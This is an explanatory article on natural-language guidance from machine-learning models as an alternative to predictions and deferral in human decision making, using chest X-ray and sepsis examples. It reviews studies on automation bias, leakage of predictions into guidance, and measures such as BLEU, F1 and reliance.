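# Natural-language guidance instead of predictions for human decision makers

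## How machines support human decisions, and why guidance was proposed

Natural-language guidance is text that a machine-learning model writes to help a person decide a case, without giving the decision itself. It belongs to hybrid decision making, which pairs human experts with models in the hope of making better decisions, or equally good ones with less effort. The field usually studies decisions that few people want to automate fully, such as medical diagnoses and bail rulings. In *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) named the approach "learning to guide" and proposed it as an alternative to the field's prevailing method, in which a model decides some cases alone and hands the rest to a person.

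### One X-ray, three arrangements

Banerjee and colleagues begin with a doctor who has to diagnose lung disease from a chest X-ray. For example, the patient might be short of breath, and the doctor must decide whether to treat for pneumonia. The hospital has a model trained on many thousands of earlier scans, and someone must choose what output the doctor receives from it.

The simplest option is to show the person the model's own answer to the question they have to decide. This answer is called a prediction, and it is also a recommendation if the person sees it as advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) showed clinicians a score from 0 to 100 for each of three common causes of breathing failure, including pneumonia, with 50 as the threshold for a positive diagnosis. The doctor in the example would see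 something like "pneumonia, 81" beside the scan and could accept or overrule it.

Under learning to defer, a rule assigns each case to either the model or the doctor. If the case goes to the model, the model's answer becomes the diagnosis, and the doctor may never see the scan. If it goes to the doctor, the scan arrives without the model's answer, perhaps with a notice like the one Jabbour and colleagues used, "the model defers to you".

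With guidance, the doctor receives every scan with a few sentences describing it. These might describe a patchy opacity at the base of the left lung, a heart of normal size, and no fluid around the lungs. The description doesn't mention pneumonia, and the doctor has to work out whether such an opacity, in a patient with this history, is an infection or something else.

### Learning to defer

The method goes back to *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017). It combines a classifier, f(x), which takes a case x and returns an answer, with a deferral rule, d(x), which takes the same case and returns either "machine" or "human". In the original version, the model outputs either an answer or PASS. An answer becomes the system's final decision, while PASS sends the case to the human, who decides instead.

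Models that can abstain are older than this. In rejection learning, the earlier approach, training charges the model a fixed penalty for every case it passes up, so it abstains wherever its own confidence is low. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the loss (a measure of error) that the human incurs on that very case. Write s = 1 if the model passes and s = 0 if it answers. Training then minimises, summed over all cases:

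(1 − s) × loss of the model's answer + s × loss of the human's answer

The paper proves that the new objective would reduce to the old one if the human were equally good at everything, because the human's loss would then be constant. In practice, people are better at some cases than others. The paper gives the example of a model that does badly on melanomas without pigment and a doctor who does even worse on them, so the model should answer despite its uncertainty. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) state that the best rule is to hand a case to the expert only if the classifier's expected error on it exceeds the expert's.

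Deferral can take into account what the person is good at, though some simpler methods consider only the model's uncertainty. *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models* (Banerjee, Teso and colleagues, 2024), a longer and later statement of the case for guidance, makes this distinction.

Deferral is attractive because it saves labour. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) built a deferral rule for photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten of these photographs contain no animal. The rule passes an image to a person when the model's score falls inside a middle band, where a person is more likely than the model to be right. It deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test images, and the researchers estimate that it would cut a month's checking from 302 hours to about three. The model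 was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

### Over-trust

Banerjee, Teso and Passerini criticized this arrangement because people over-trust the decisions the machine makes and get no help with the cases it leaves to them, which are typically the hardest.

The 2023 paper attributes the over-trust to anchoring bias, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) models this bias mathematically. In the model, a person weighs the evidence of the case, the machine's prediction and a prior expectation. An ideal reasoner would multiply the three together as probabilities. Anchoring raises the prediction's factor to a power greater than 1, so the prediction counts for more than it should and the other two count for less.

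The researchers then measured this anchoring effect in 47 crowdworkers, who predicted whether students would pass or fail a class while seeing a model's prediction. They told participants that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched this figure. In eight of the 36 test cases, all of medium difficulty, they replaced the model's correct prediction with the wrong one. Participants disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had ten seconds per case, and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. This fits the standard account, in which people start from the anchor and adjust away from it until they run out of time or patience. The statistical evidence for the effect of time is not very strong, since the confidence interval for the slope only just excludes zero. Because every test case came with a prediction, the experiment also does not show how the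 same people would have done without an anchor.

Automation bias is the related tendency to favour a suggestion because it comes from an automated system. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, studied it in 27 radiologists, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, but still sharply, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was fictitious, and a deployed system would presumably be wrong less often than twelve times in forty, so the figures measure how strong the bias can be, not how often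 it causes harm in a clinic.

Part of the reason may be that people look less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which median sensitivity (the share of cancers that a reader catches) dropped from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. In those cases, readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

Researchers distinguish the two biases in different ways. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study in which Filippo Pesapane's team distinguished them by whether the machine's advice or the radiologist's own reading came first. The team counted automation bias when the advice came first, and anchoring when the radiologist read the case correctly and then revised toward the machine's error. When the team secretly shifted the machine's recommendations by one category, automation bias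 occurred in 65 of 180 cases and anchoring in 61 of 180. The study had only six readers, but reading the case first did little to protect them from the machine's errors.

These experiments are good evidence that seeing a wrong recommendation damages human judgement, but they are less clearly evidence against learning to defer. In each experiment, people saw a recommendation and then made the decision themselves. In the scheme of Madras and colleagues, the machine's decisions on its share of the cases take effect without human review, so there is no one to be anchored by them. The objection about anchoring applies to a deferral system if someone has to check or sign the machine's decisions. It applies at least as strongly to showing a recommendation on every case, which is not learning to defer. Pure deferral does remove human oversight from the machine's share of the cases, and Banerjee and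 colleagues also raise this objection, noting that governments increasingly require such oversight.

### No help on the hard cases

When a model defers cases to people, the ones it would have got wrong tend to be hard for them too. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 online participants 80 images that their rule had deferred, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half. With no information about the model, participants judged 58.4% of the images correctly, not far above chance. They were correct on 66.3% of the images the model had got right and 50.5% of those it had got wrong.

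Showing people the model's uncertain prediction lowered their average accuracy across the conditions from 60.2% to 57.8%. On images the model had misclassified, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time. By contrast, telling people only that the model had deferred raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. The researchers suspect that people took the notice as a sign that the image was difficult and concentrated harder.

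Such a notice can also do harm. Jabbour and colleagues had 259 clinicians treat patients described in written cases. On conditions where the model was nearly always wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI, 50% of the time when shown the wrong prediction, and 55% of the time when a deferral notice replaced it. The gap between 55% and 62% could be due to chance, but clinicians failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases after a deferral notice, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction about pneumonia as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though each had ticked a box confirming that a deferral did not mean this. The study also withheld wrong predictions more accurately than any real system could, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to identify them.

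People do seem to need help on deferred cases, and the model's answer seems to be a poor form of help. Providing something better may not require giving up deferral. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, accept this criticism, citing Banerjee, Teso and Passerini, but keep deferral. Their language model sends uncertain cases to a human together with guidance.

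Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested a rule that assigns each case to the model alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with AI help. On 324 chest X-rays this reached 97.5% accuracy while sending 38.2% of cases to people. Radiologists with AI help on every case reached 92.3%, and ordinary deferral 92.0%. These results call for caution because the researchers pooled the readings of up to ten radiologists into one composite expert, so the results don't measure any actual radiologist's performance. The rule also did equally well when its only input was the name of the pathology, so it had learned to assign cases by disease rather than by individual scan. And "guidance" in their sense can be a suggested label with a confidence level, which is a recommendation. Still, this type of system is a serious rival because it answers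 the complaint about unaided cases and keeps much of the saving in labour.

### Learning to guide

Learning to guide drops the deferral rule. It replaces the classifier f(x), which returns an answer, with a generator trained to take a case x and return a text g. The person then decides using both the case and the text. The machine decides no cases on its own, so, according to the 2023 paper, responsibility cannot shift to it.

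Guidance gives up the labour savings of deferral, because someone has to look at every scan. For the Serengeti photographs, that would mean going back to 302 hours of work a month. Banerjee and colleagues accept this, and intend the framework for decisions where mistakes are serious enough, or the law strict enough, that a person has to be in control throughout.

To write about an X-ray, the generator has to be a vision-language model, which takes an image and produces text about it. The 2024 paper uses models from research on automatic radiology reports. In one of them, R2Gen, an image network extracts numerical features from patches of the scan, an encoder turns these into an internal representation, and a decoder converts that representation into a report word by word. Because similar scans tend to have similar reports, R2Gen also has a memory component that stores recurring patterns for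 reuse. It is trained on a public collection of 377,110 scans and 227,835 reports. A report in this collection has a "findings" section, which describes what the radiologist sees, and an "impression" section, which gives the radiologist's opinion of what is wrong. R2Gen learns to write the findings. Its training does not favour the details that determine a particular diagnosis, so the framework includes a fine-tuning method, SLOG.

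The 2024 paper also lists five requirements for a good arrangement. Complementarity means that person and machine together do better on average than either alone, or equally well with less effort. Synergy means the same for an individual case, so that the two contributions combine into a better decision about a particular patient. Reliability means that the joint decisions are more dependable than those of either party. The guidance must also be interpretable, meaning that the expert can understand it, and informative, meaning that it is relevant to the decision.

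Learning to defer can achieve complementarity by sending each case to whichever of the human and the machine is better at it, but it cannot achieve synergy, because only one of them works on each case. This is a stronger argument for guidance than the one based on over-trust, because it holds even if the doctor does not over-trust the machine. But it also supports systems like that of Sun and colleagues, which give help on some of the cases they hand over.

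Banerjee and colleagues expect text that is interpretable and informative to meet the other three requirements too. They reason that helping with individual cases should raise average performance, and that a doctor who understands the text can judge how far to rely on it. Both steps are plausible, but they are empirical claims. A sentence about an opacity can be clear and relevant to the diagnosis but false, and understanding it doesn't protect the doctor from the error unless they look at the scan again.

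The two demands on the text can also conflict. In a follow-up from the same group, *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance*, Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026) find existing guidance hard to digest because it combines information about every possible outcome. Their method first selects a smaller set of outcomes for the text to cover, with a statistical cap on the share of true conditions that the selection misses.

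## What guidance looks like and when it amounts to a prediction

Guidance can take forms other than a radiology report. *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* treats models as advisers that convey "not what to decide but how to decide". The advice can be any representation of a case that is found to help people decide well, and people take part in the training so that the model learns such representations. Most systems fix the form of the advice in advance, and some forms reveal much more than others about what the model would have answered.

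### The main forms

Banerjee and colleagues use guidance that describes findings, as in the X-ray example. In their diagnostic task, the decision maker marks each of 14 labels as present, absent or unclear. Some labels, like pneumonia, are interpretations of what the scan shows, while others, like a fracture, are things a radiologist would simply report seeing.

In highlighting, the model marks the parts of a case that matter, without adding any words, and the person reads them. For instance, someone checking a claim about when a bridge opened might see two sentences marked in a long encyclopaedia article, one giving the planned date and one describing a delay.

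A system can also retrieve similar past cases. For a new chest X-ray, it might show the most similar scan from a patient with pneumonia and the most similar scan from a patient without it, and leave the comparison to the doctor. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, call this neutral decision support. But a classifier's internal measure of similarity is designed to separate the classes, so it can pair images that look quite different to a person. The researchers therefore trained a network on both the correct labels and people's judgements of which of two images looked closer to a third. With examples chosen by this network, laypeople classified 79.1% of the pneumonia X-rays correctly, 15.3% more than with examples chosen by an ordinary classifier. Radiologists might gain less, since they already know what pneumonia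 looks like.

Guidance can also take the form of a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social topics were logically valid. Participants recognised more of the flawed statements when the system turned the relevant information into a question than when it gave no feedback. They also recognised more with questions than with explanations from a system that was always correct.

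Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, built a prototype for treating chronic low back pain. One of its questions points out that a 47-year-old patient is close to a warning threshold of 50 and asks whether age is relevant. Another asks when the patient had earlier surgery, and where on the spine. Six spine specialists generally thought the questions would not help them much, because they already considered previous surgery and thought age less important. They thought the questions could be useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or for novices who might otherwise just follow the system. The question about surgery also reveals a weakness in the model, which counts any earlier operation, even one from 20 years ago that a clinician might disregard.

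A system can point out what is unusual in a case, such as a heart rate much higher or lower than in similar patients. Other designs set out evidence for and against each option, or give a model's reasons but hide its recommendation.

### Eight cues in intensive care

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of information in the treatment of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors raise the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids or with vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels, and may later remove excess fluid with diuretics. Each treatment can do harm, and the guidelines leave much to judgement. Researchers have built systems that recommend sepsis treatments, but according to the paper, no hospital has adopted one.

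The paper treats a decision-support display as a collection of "reasoning cues", separate pieces of information that can each affect a person's thinking. All eight cues in the study came from one model, trained on the records of about 15,000 intensive-care patients to estimate how similar two patients' conditions are. For a new patient, the model finds the 100 most similar earlier cases, and each cue summarises something about those cases.

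| Cue | What the doctor saw | Influence on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent features | Features most typical of similar patients | None observed |
| Unusual features | Features that differed most from similar patients | Made doctors resolve contradictions in their assessment |
| Risk score | Chance of death, or of needing vasopressors later | Extreme scores confirmed a view; moderate ones prompted doctors to gather information |
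| Difference in risk between plans | Whether similar patients did better or worse on a given plan | Decided between plans, raised doubts or suggested new explanations |
| How common an action was | How often doctors chose a plan for similar patients | Reassured doctors if common, raised doubts if rare |
| Consensus | Whether more than 60% of similar cases received the same plan | Tipped close choices; its absence suggested that several plans were acceptable |
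| Plan mention | The name of a treatment somewhere on the display | Made doctors consider that treatment |
| Recommended plan | A plan presented as the best | Doctors adopted it, adapted it or argued against it |

Only the two cues about features describe the case without referring to outcomes or treatments. The risk score predicts what will happen to the patient, not what the doctor should do.

Before testing the cues, two researchers joined six intensive-care teams at four hospitals on their morning rounds and interviewed clinicians afterwards. The clinicians mostly wanted help with complex cases. One called their unit an "evidence-free zone", and clinicians' habits differed a lot even within one hospital system.

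The second study therefore used four complicated cases from real records. In video sessions, 25 physicians in specialist training thought aloud as they worked through them. Each physician saw a different AI display on each of three cases and none on the fourth. The researchers coded every hypothesis, doubt and plan, and found eleven patterns in how the cues affected these.

Merely mentioning a treatment seems to have had a large effect on whether doctors considered it. One patient needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had received too much fluid, and every AI display for his case mentioned diuretics. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those gave them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference could still be chance. The displays also contained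 other cues, some of which favoured diuretics. Still, people who write guidance have reason to be careful, because a text can steer readers just by naming an option.

The unusual-features cue flagged a history of heart-valve disease in a woman in her sixties, which is a reason to be careful with fluids. But her notes showed that a recent heart scan had shown no valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the cue looked for further evidence, concluded that the old problem had resolved, and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. Checking the cue therefore led most of the doctors who saw it to the opposite of what it suggested at face value.

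Cues about other doctors' behaviour had a more direct effect. In four cases, doctors dropped a plan after seeing that few colleagues had chosen it. One was about to stop fluids and give diuretics, but noticed that "pretty much nobody did that" and looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid. When the display showed no consensus, or no difference in risk between plans, some doctors were relieved to learn that there was probably no single right answer.

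Doctors rarely accepted a recommendation that contradicted their first assessment. All six who saw a direct recommendation to take the man in his seventies off his second vasopressor agreed with it, but most doctors who had not seen it were leaning that way too. Disagreeing could also help doctors think, as when one objected to advice against vasopressors and worked out a possible diagnosis that explained why the patient needed them. In other cases, a surprising recommendation led doctors to think of new reasons for it and then follow it. It's hard to tell from a transcript whether those reasons were insights or rationalisations.

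The physicians valued the cues most for decisions that guidelines did not settle, such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw a treatment. For routine steps they wanted confirmation at most. A cue also had to fit the question they were working on. One doctor thought mortality was the right outcome to predict, while another was thinking about how to get patients off vasopressors. Several wanted to see unusual features only after forming their own impression, or when a patient was not improving. In complex cases they preferred concrete statistics about similar patients, which one called "true data", to broad recommendations.

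Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether any cue made decisions more accurate, and they observed only five or six decisions per combination of display and case. The study is therefore better evidence of how doctors take cues into account than of which cues a hospital should use.

### When a description gives the answer

A pleural effusion is a collection of fluid between the lung and the chest wall. "There is a pleural effusion" is an ordinary sentence in the findings section of a report. But in Banerjee and colleagues' task, pleural effusion is also one of the 14 labels the doctor has to decide, so guidance that includes this sentence gives the doctor a diagnosis for that label.

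Suppose that 20% of patients have an effusion, and that the sentence appears in the guidance for 90% of patients who have one and 10% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients, 200 have an effusion, and 180 of them get the sentence. So do 80 of the 800 patients without an effusion. A reader who sees the sentence and knows nothing else about the patient should conclude:

P(effusion | sentence) = 180 / (180 + 80) ≈ 69%

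A classifier that outputs "effusion: positive" with the same error rates also raises the probability from 20% to 69%, because the calculation uses only how often the output appears with and without the condition, whether the output is a sentence or a label. Leaving the sentence out lowers the probability to 2.7%, since only 20 of the 740 patients who don't get it have an effusion.

Guidance can leak more or less of the prediction it was meant to leave out. If a vaguer sentence appeared in 60% of positive cases and 30% of negative ones, it would raise the probability only to 33%. It would leak less of the prediction but also be less useful for this diagnosis.

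Training a model to write useful guidance can push it towards leakage. SLOG rewards text that leads to correct decisions, and text that contains the answer does this very well. In one example from Banerjee and colleagues, the tuned guidance shares phrases with the radiologist's impression, although the model was never trained to imitate impressions. They reasonably take this as a sign that the guidance has become more relevant to the diagnosis, but the text has also moved closer to stating the diagnosis. In their test on synthetic images, simple rules could extract the decisions directly from the captions.

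A system can also reveal its prediction through what it selects. If it highlighted the top of the lung whenever it predicted a healthy patient and the bottom whenever it predicted pneumonia, doctors would soon learn to infer the prediction from the location, even if the highlighted areas showed nothing of interest. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that highlighting chosen based on the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is by leaving out features that count against it.

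*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes a way to keep highlighting from encoding a prediction. The model uncovers features in rounds, chooses each new one using only the values it has already uncovered, and can't take any back. Its choices therefore can't encode the label or anything it has left hidden. The uncovered features may still strongly suggest one answer, but only through their own values. This guarantee doesn't cover a model that looks at the whole scan and then writes about it.

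Past cases can also reveal the model's prediction. Liu and colleagues tested a "persuasive" selection that pairs the most similar example from the predicted class with the least similar example from the other class. They simulated a person who sorted pictures of two fictional insects by paying attention only to features unrelated to the species. Without help, this person was 50% accurate, no better than guessing. With the persuasive pairs, accuracy rose to 100%, the same as the classifier's, because the simulated person was just passing on the classifier's answer. Neutral pairs raised accuracy to 75.9%, so they also revealed something about the answer. The researchers used the persuasive selection only to test their similarity measure, and they warn that it would probably cause over-reliance in practice.

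Questions can reveal the system's prediction more openly than any other form of guidance. In the back-pain prototype, a question about how confident the clinician is includes the system's rating of surgery as the most effective treatment, at 59.92%. Fischer and colleagues are also developing a version in which a language model writes the questions, using the system's prediction and the features for and against it. One of them is why the clinician would prioritise conservative care despite the patient's prior surgery and other concerns, which makes the system's preferred treatment clear.

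### Measuring leakage

The simplest test is to hide the case, see how well a person or another model can recover the label from the guidance alone, and compare the result with a baseline. In the effusion example, someone who always guesses "no effusion" is right 80% of the time, and someone who goes by the sentence is right 90% of the time. Accuracy understates this gain. In information theory, uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is measured in bits, and an even chance is one bit. The sentence reduces the uncertainty from 0.72 bits to 0.36, or by about half.

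In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) aimed to separate this effect from whatever else a text contributes. They studied explanations of a model's answers, and counted an explanation as useful if it helped an observer predict what the model answered. An observer's ability to do this is called simulatability. The observer in their tests was itself a language model, trained to predict the answer from the case and the explanation together, and from either one alone.

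For a case x, an explanation e and the model's answer ŷ, the method first checks whether the observer can predict ŷ from e alone. If so, the explanation counts as leaking. Within the leaking group and the non-leaking group separately, the method then computes:

gain = accuracy given x and e − accuracy given x alone

The leakage-adjusted score is the average of the two gains, regardless of how many explanations each group contains. Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak, and that they raise the observer's correct predictions from 70 to 78, a gain of 10 percentage points. The other 20 lower them from 10 to 9, a loss of 5 points. The overall improvement is 7 points, but the adjusted score is only 2.5, because the explanations that don't give the answer away slightly reduce the observer's accuracy.

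The adjustment can greatly change how a method is rated. In a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, one method's explanations let the observer predict the model's answer 93.7% of the time, but its adjusted score was −15.8. The explanations that didn't leak the model's answer tended to mislead the observer.

Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time on commonsense questions and 97% on the sentence task. They don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. Part of the 97% may come from how the data were collected. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) found that a model could recover almost every label from the passages that people had marked in the same dataset. The paper suggests leakage as the cause, because the annotators had followed different instructions for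 different labels.

In the 2020 study, crowdworkers gave higher ratings to explanations that leaked the answer, and leakage predicted their ratings better than anything else the researchers tested. Developers who choose guidance by how much users like it may therefore choose the text that leaks the most. The automatic test also missed many leaks. When three of the researchers took the observer's place, they could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations the test had classed as non-leaking.

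The researchers also tried to train models to leak less, by rewarding explanations that helped an observer who saw the case and penalising those that were enough without the case. This reduced leakage in one model from 85.6% to 75.2%. Only one of the four models trained this way had a statistically significant change in its adjusted score.

Applying the method to guidance requires choosing what ŷ should be, because learning to guide has no separate classifier whose answer could leak. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) argues that a model that writes a justification from the input alone must first predict the label implicitly. If so, a guidance generator also makes a prediction, even though nobody sees it. A tester could estimate that prediction by training a classifier on the same data, or use the true diagnosis as ŷ instead. With the true diagnosis, however,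 the test can't distinguish leakage from useful evidence, because guidance has to reveal something about the diagnosis to help anyone make it.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to tell the two apart. Their method trains a small model on the explanations alone to find the words that reveal the label. It then makes copies of the text in which those words point to different answers, and trains the evaluating model to ignore those words. The researchers also point out that the leakage-adjusted score is undefined if every explanation leaks the label, because one of its two groups is then empty.

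One of their examples asks whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A good explanation states that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people, and that people can ride horses. An explanation that leaks the label just says that the answer is true. Across the dataset, the factual explanations scored 0.121 on an ordinary measure of information, and the bare answers scored 0.673. On the corrected measure, they scored 0.115 and 0.038 respectively. The method would work poorly on "There is a pleural effusion" because the words that leak the label are also the finding, so an evaluator that ignores them has nothing left to score.

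*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still trains stand-in readers as Hase and colleagues did. But such tests can go wrong. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used large language models as the readers and found that these models often solved the task themselves and barely changed their answers when given an explanation. Hiding the class names behind labels like "Class 1" stopped this, but then the best-scoring explanation was one that only revealed which class each label stood for. The researchers recommend including a deliberately leaking explanation in every such comparison. For guidance, this would mean testing it against a text that only states the prediction. If the guidance does no better than that text, there is no sign that its extra sentences help.

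### What still separates guidance from a prediction

The 69% applies to a reader who sees only the sentence. A doctor can also look at the scan, has other decisions to make, and has information about the patient that the model lacks. Each could justify treating guidance differently from a prediction, but none justifies it for every sentence.

A doctor can check the effusion sentence against the image. If doctors who look again reject three quarters of the false statements and 5% of the true ones, 171 true and 20 false statements remain of the original 260, so about 90% of the remaining statements are right. A bare label saying "pleural effusion: positive" would bring the same benefit, since it makes the same claim about the same scan. How well a doctor can check a claim depends on whether it is about something visible. "Pneumonia" is harder to check, because the same opacity can have several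 causes. A longer description can be easier to check than a label if it says where to look, for example by mentioning fluid at the base of the left lung, but "There is a pleural effusion" gives no location.

The sentence also bears on more than one decision. An effusion can accompany pneumonia, heart failure or cancer, and it may affect whether to order an ultrasound or drain the fluid. The sentence gives evidence on all of these questions without settling them, but it directly answers whether there is an effusion. A developer therefore can't classify a text as guidance or a prediction without specifying the decision. In the 14-label task, the sentence is a prediction for one label and may be guidance for several others.

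The need to combine the text with other knowledge most clearly separates guidance from a prediction, though again only for some decisions. A doctor deciding whether to treat for pneumonia has to consider the effusion together with the patient's temperature, history and blood tests, and two doctors could accept the sentence about the effusion and still reasonably disagree about treatment. Similarly, doctors in the sepsis study had to weigh the heart-valve cue against the recent heart scan. But a doctor filling in the effusion label only has to copy the sentence. The sentence's form doesn't prevent this, and a busy doctor has good reason to do it.

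## How the usefulness of guidance is measured

Guidance is useful if people decide better with it than without it. Testing this takes experts' time, so researchers often start with easier measures. They compare the guidance with a radiologist's report, let a classifier make the decisions, or ask users for their opinion of the guidance, but none of these can establish that it improves anyone's decisions.

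### Overlap with a reference report

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how much wording a generated text shares with a reference text. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) defines it as the geometric mean of n-gram precisions. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and n-gram precision is the share of these runs in the generated text that also occur in the reference. BLEU-4, the usual version, uses runs of one to four words.

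Suppose a radiologist wrote "there is a small left pleural effusion" and the model writes "there is no small left pleural effusion". Six of the model's seven words match, and so do four of its six two-word runs, two of its five three-word runs and one of its four four-word runs:

BLEU-4 = (6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5 × 1/4)^(1/4) ≈ 0.49

"A little fluid lies beside the left lung" means nearly the same as the radiologist's sentence, but its BLEU score is 0 because the two sentences have no two consecutive words in common. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, which reduces such extremes, but it still undervalues paraphrases. According to *RadEval* (2025), such scores work poorly for radiology because they are insensitive to paraphrase and clinical correctness.

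The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *CRIMSON* (2026) tested whether automatic scores ranked reports as radiologists would in 30 test cases, and every older score matched the radiologists in fewer than 35% of them. However, the developers of a competing score built that test, and their own score matched in all 30. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), which concerns a type of CT scan, found that reports with higher overlap had fewer omissions (correlations of −0.45 to −0.48) and, less clearly, fewer incorrect statements (−0.32 to −0.36). Overlap therefore seems to be a rough measure of how complete a report is, and a less reliable measure of whether its statements are correct.

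Another problem with using BLEU to score guidance is that the radiologist wrote the reference report to document a scan. A text that includes only the two findings relevant to a decision will therefore score lower than one that repeats the whole report.

### Accuracy of a human proxy

Researchers can also test what someone could decide from the text by using a classifier in place of a person to infer the diagnosis from it. For chest X-rays, a common choice is CheXbert, which labels 14 observations in a report as positive, negative, uncertain or blank.

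In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 patients have a pleural effusion. A proxy could decide "effusion" whenever the guidance mentions one.

| | Effusion present | Effusion absent |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy decides "effusion" | 180 | 80 |
| Proxy decides "no effusion" | 20 | 720 |

Precision is the share of the proxy's positive decisions that are right, 180 / 260 or 69%. Recall is the share of real effusions that it finds, 180 / 200 or 90%. F1 combines them in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

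F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.78

F1 leaves out the 720 patients whom the proxy correctly cleared, which makes it stricter than accuracy for rare conditions. A proxy that never diagnoses an effusion is 80% accurate here, but its recall and F1 are zero.

With 14 conditions, the method of averaging also matters. Suppose ten patients have a fracture and the proxy finds two of them, with two false positives, for an F1 of 0.29. Macro-averaging gives each condition equal weight, so the average for effusions and fractures is 0.53. Micro-averaging pools the counts before computing F1 and gives 0.77, which almost completely hides the failure on fractures.

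The choice of proxy also affects the score. *S-RRG-Bench* (2025) points out that the classifier's mistakes carry over into the F1. More seriously, a proxy that reads only the text rewards text that leaks the answer. A better test also gives the proxy the scan and measures what the text adds, as Hase and colleagues did with explanations. Even then, a high score shows only that the text contains usable information. A person may not use it as well as a classifier does, because people get tired and weigh the text against their own first impressions.

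### Ratings by users

In the original proposal for learning to guide, the decision maker scores each text for how well it supports a decision. For the first experiment, however, Banerjee and colleagues computed these "human judgments" from the labels of existing reports. A report's score was the sum of its labels: 1 for each condition described as present, −1 for each described as absent, and 0 for each that was unclear or not mentioned. A report that confirms pneumonia and rules out a fracture therefore scores 0, the same as a report that mentions neither. Banerjee and colleagues leave a proper evaluation of the guidance to future work.

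Real ratings have a different weakness, because people's reports of their own reliance match their behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. Self-reported reliance correlated at only 0.26 with how often they used the system's explanations. Participants who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the system less.

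Ratings are still the simplest way to learn whether a text is clear or tiring to read, and whether doctors would want to keep using it. But they are a poor way to choose between two versions of guidance, especially since the crowdworkers in Hase and colleagues' study preferred explanations that gave the answer away.

### Reliance with and without a recommendation

The most direct measure of guidance is how accurately real users decide with it, but average accuracy may not show what happens when the machine is wrong. Researchers also measure over-reliance (following the machine when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms.

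Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers had not settled on one way of counting this. Ten of the experiments looked only at the advice and the final decision. By that count, a doctor who would have missed a cancer anyway is over-relying if the machine misses it too. Another ten recorded what people decided before they saw the advice, which makes two more informative measures possible. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets them out:

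- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person ended up right.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stayed right.

Suppose a doctor starts out wrong on 40 cases where the AI is right, and corrects 28 of them. On another 20 cases the doctor starts out right and the AI is wrong, and the doctor keeps the right answer on nine. Relative AI reliance is then 28/40, or 70%, and relative self-reliance is 9/20, or 45%. Both figures are needed because a change in the display can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to adopt correct advice than feature-based explanations did, but less likely to resist wrong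 advice than no explanation did.

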